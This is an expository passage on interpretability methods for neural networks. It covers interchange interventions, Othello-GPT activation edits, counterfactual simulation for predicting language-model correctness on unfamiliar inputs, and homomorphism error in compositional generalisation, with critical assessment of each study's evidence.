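### Control, uniqueness, necessity and location

If a match holds up and the map is sound, we can control the network's output through the matched part, at least with the kinds of interventions tested. We also know that this part has a causal role on the tested inputs. Both results are useful whether or not we call the part a representation.

The match doesn't show that the proposed algorithm is the only one that fits, since a network that adds several numbers can match algorithms that compute many different partial sums. It also doesn't show that the network needs the matched part. Suppose a network copies an input of −1 or 1 into two units, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and outputs the sign of $2U_1 + U_2$. Swapping $U_1$ between runs always changes the output as predicted, so the IIA is 100%. But if we set $U_1$ to 0, every answer is still right because $U_2$ still holds the input.

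Redundancy can also weaken an intervention. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers changed the move it predicted by editing the board position represented in its activations for the last token. Editing one layer had some effect, but editing several worked better, probably because later layers could still use information about the real board from the activations for earlier tokens.

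A match in a rotated subspace also provides little evidence about individual neurons, since one direction can involve thousands of them. Researchers have to test a particular neuron before claiming that it represents a property.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar inputs

The remaining step is to show that a part of the network has the same content for untested inputs. If the child in the earlier example succeeded with faces but failed with arrows, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the child's internal state represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain. They cite Shea for a stricter rule, under which we should speak of representations only if they play a central role in explaining how a system generalises to new cases. They find this rule sensible when the aim is to predict how the system will behave in such cases.

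*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of prediction on five tasks, mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task is to decide whether a price lies between two others. The simpler model compares the price with each bound and requires both comparisons to succeed. The language model is right 96% of the time when prices are in dollars but only 91% when the currency format changes.

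Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, predicts whether the model's answer to an unfamiliar question is right:

1. Use distributed alignment search (DAS) on familiar questions to find the subspace for a variable of the simpler model.
2. Run the network on the unfamiliar question and record its state in that subspace.
3. Copy this state into runs on familiar questions that the network answers correctly.
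4. Check how often the output is the one that the simpler model predicts for the copied value.

If the swaps usually work, the network has probably computed the variable properly, so its answer to the unfamiliar question is likely to be right. Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For methods with several versions, the table gives the best version's score.

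| Change to the questions | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Probe at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency format | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Names from another language in the "John and Mary" task | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Factual questions in another language | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Multiple choice with distracting text | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Longer prompts in an instruction-following task | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

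Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings with changed questions. On average, it improved the score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

Part of this advantage may come from the extra runs rather than the choice of subspace. A fairer test of the subspace is to train the same kind of probe inside and outside it. Across the ten settings, probes averaged 0.78 on the causal variables and 0.68 on the remaining activations. The probes on the causal variables generalised better in seven of them.

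A high IIA didn't guarantee good predictions either, so Shea's standard requires more than a high IIA. The two scores generally rose together, but the relationship disappeared as the IIA approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, it might register a price correctly and then make a mistake in a later comparison.

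These results are the best evidence so far that a causal variable keeps its role on new inputs. But the method has the usual limits of DAS, since it requires a proposed simpler model and a linear map. The new questions also kept the structure of the original task. Predicting whether an answer will be right doesn't establish exactly what the variable represents.

### Homomorphism and new combinations of words

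An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, also connect generalisation to a homomorphism from language to the network's states. They train small transformers on commands such as "look then jump twice", which should produce "look jump jump". If the network handles such phrases systematically, its hidden vector for "jump twice" should be computable from its vectors for "jump" and "twice" by a rule that also works for other verbs.

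They measure departures from such a rule with the *homomorphism error*:

$$\mathrm{HE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[d\bigl(\Phi(e_1 \circ e_2),\ \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the hidden vector of an expression, $e_1 \circ e_2$ is the combined expression, $\star$ is a learned rule for combining vectors, and $d$ is a distance.

In the main experiment, An and Du inserted between 0 and 15 meaningless words into the training commands, then tested the networks on longer commands without them. As they added more meaningless words, the homomorphism error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. In a curve fitted to the results, the error accounted for 73% of the variation in average accuracy ($R^2 = 0.73$).

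Accuracy varied by only about five percentage points, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The meaningless words could also have raised the error and lowered the accuracy without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, An and Du trained more networks with a penalty on the homomorphism error. These networks had a lower error and were significantly more accurate ($p = 0.023$, with five random seeds). But An and Du compared them with networks trained in the ordinary way, so a different penalty might have helped just as much.

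The definition of the combined vector is a more serious problem. An and Du average the vectors for "jump" and "twice" instead of taking a separate vector for "jump twice" from the network. In the version used for the penalty, the learned rule receives both vectors and has to predict their average. A fixed formula could do this perfectly for any network, including one that doesn't handle phrases systematically at all, so it is unclear how much we can learn from the error about how the network combines meanings.

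*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) predicts which new commands are likely to cause mistakes in the same kind of task, whereas An and Du's result concerns only the average accuracy of whole networks. The paper ranks commands by how much a network's internal features interfere with each other on each one. Accuracy generally fell as interference rose, and differences in command length or in the training data's statistics didn't explain the effect.
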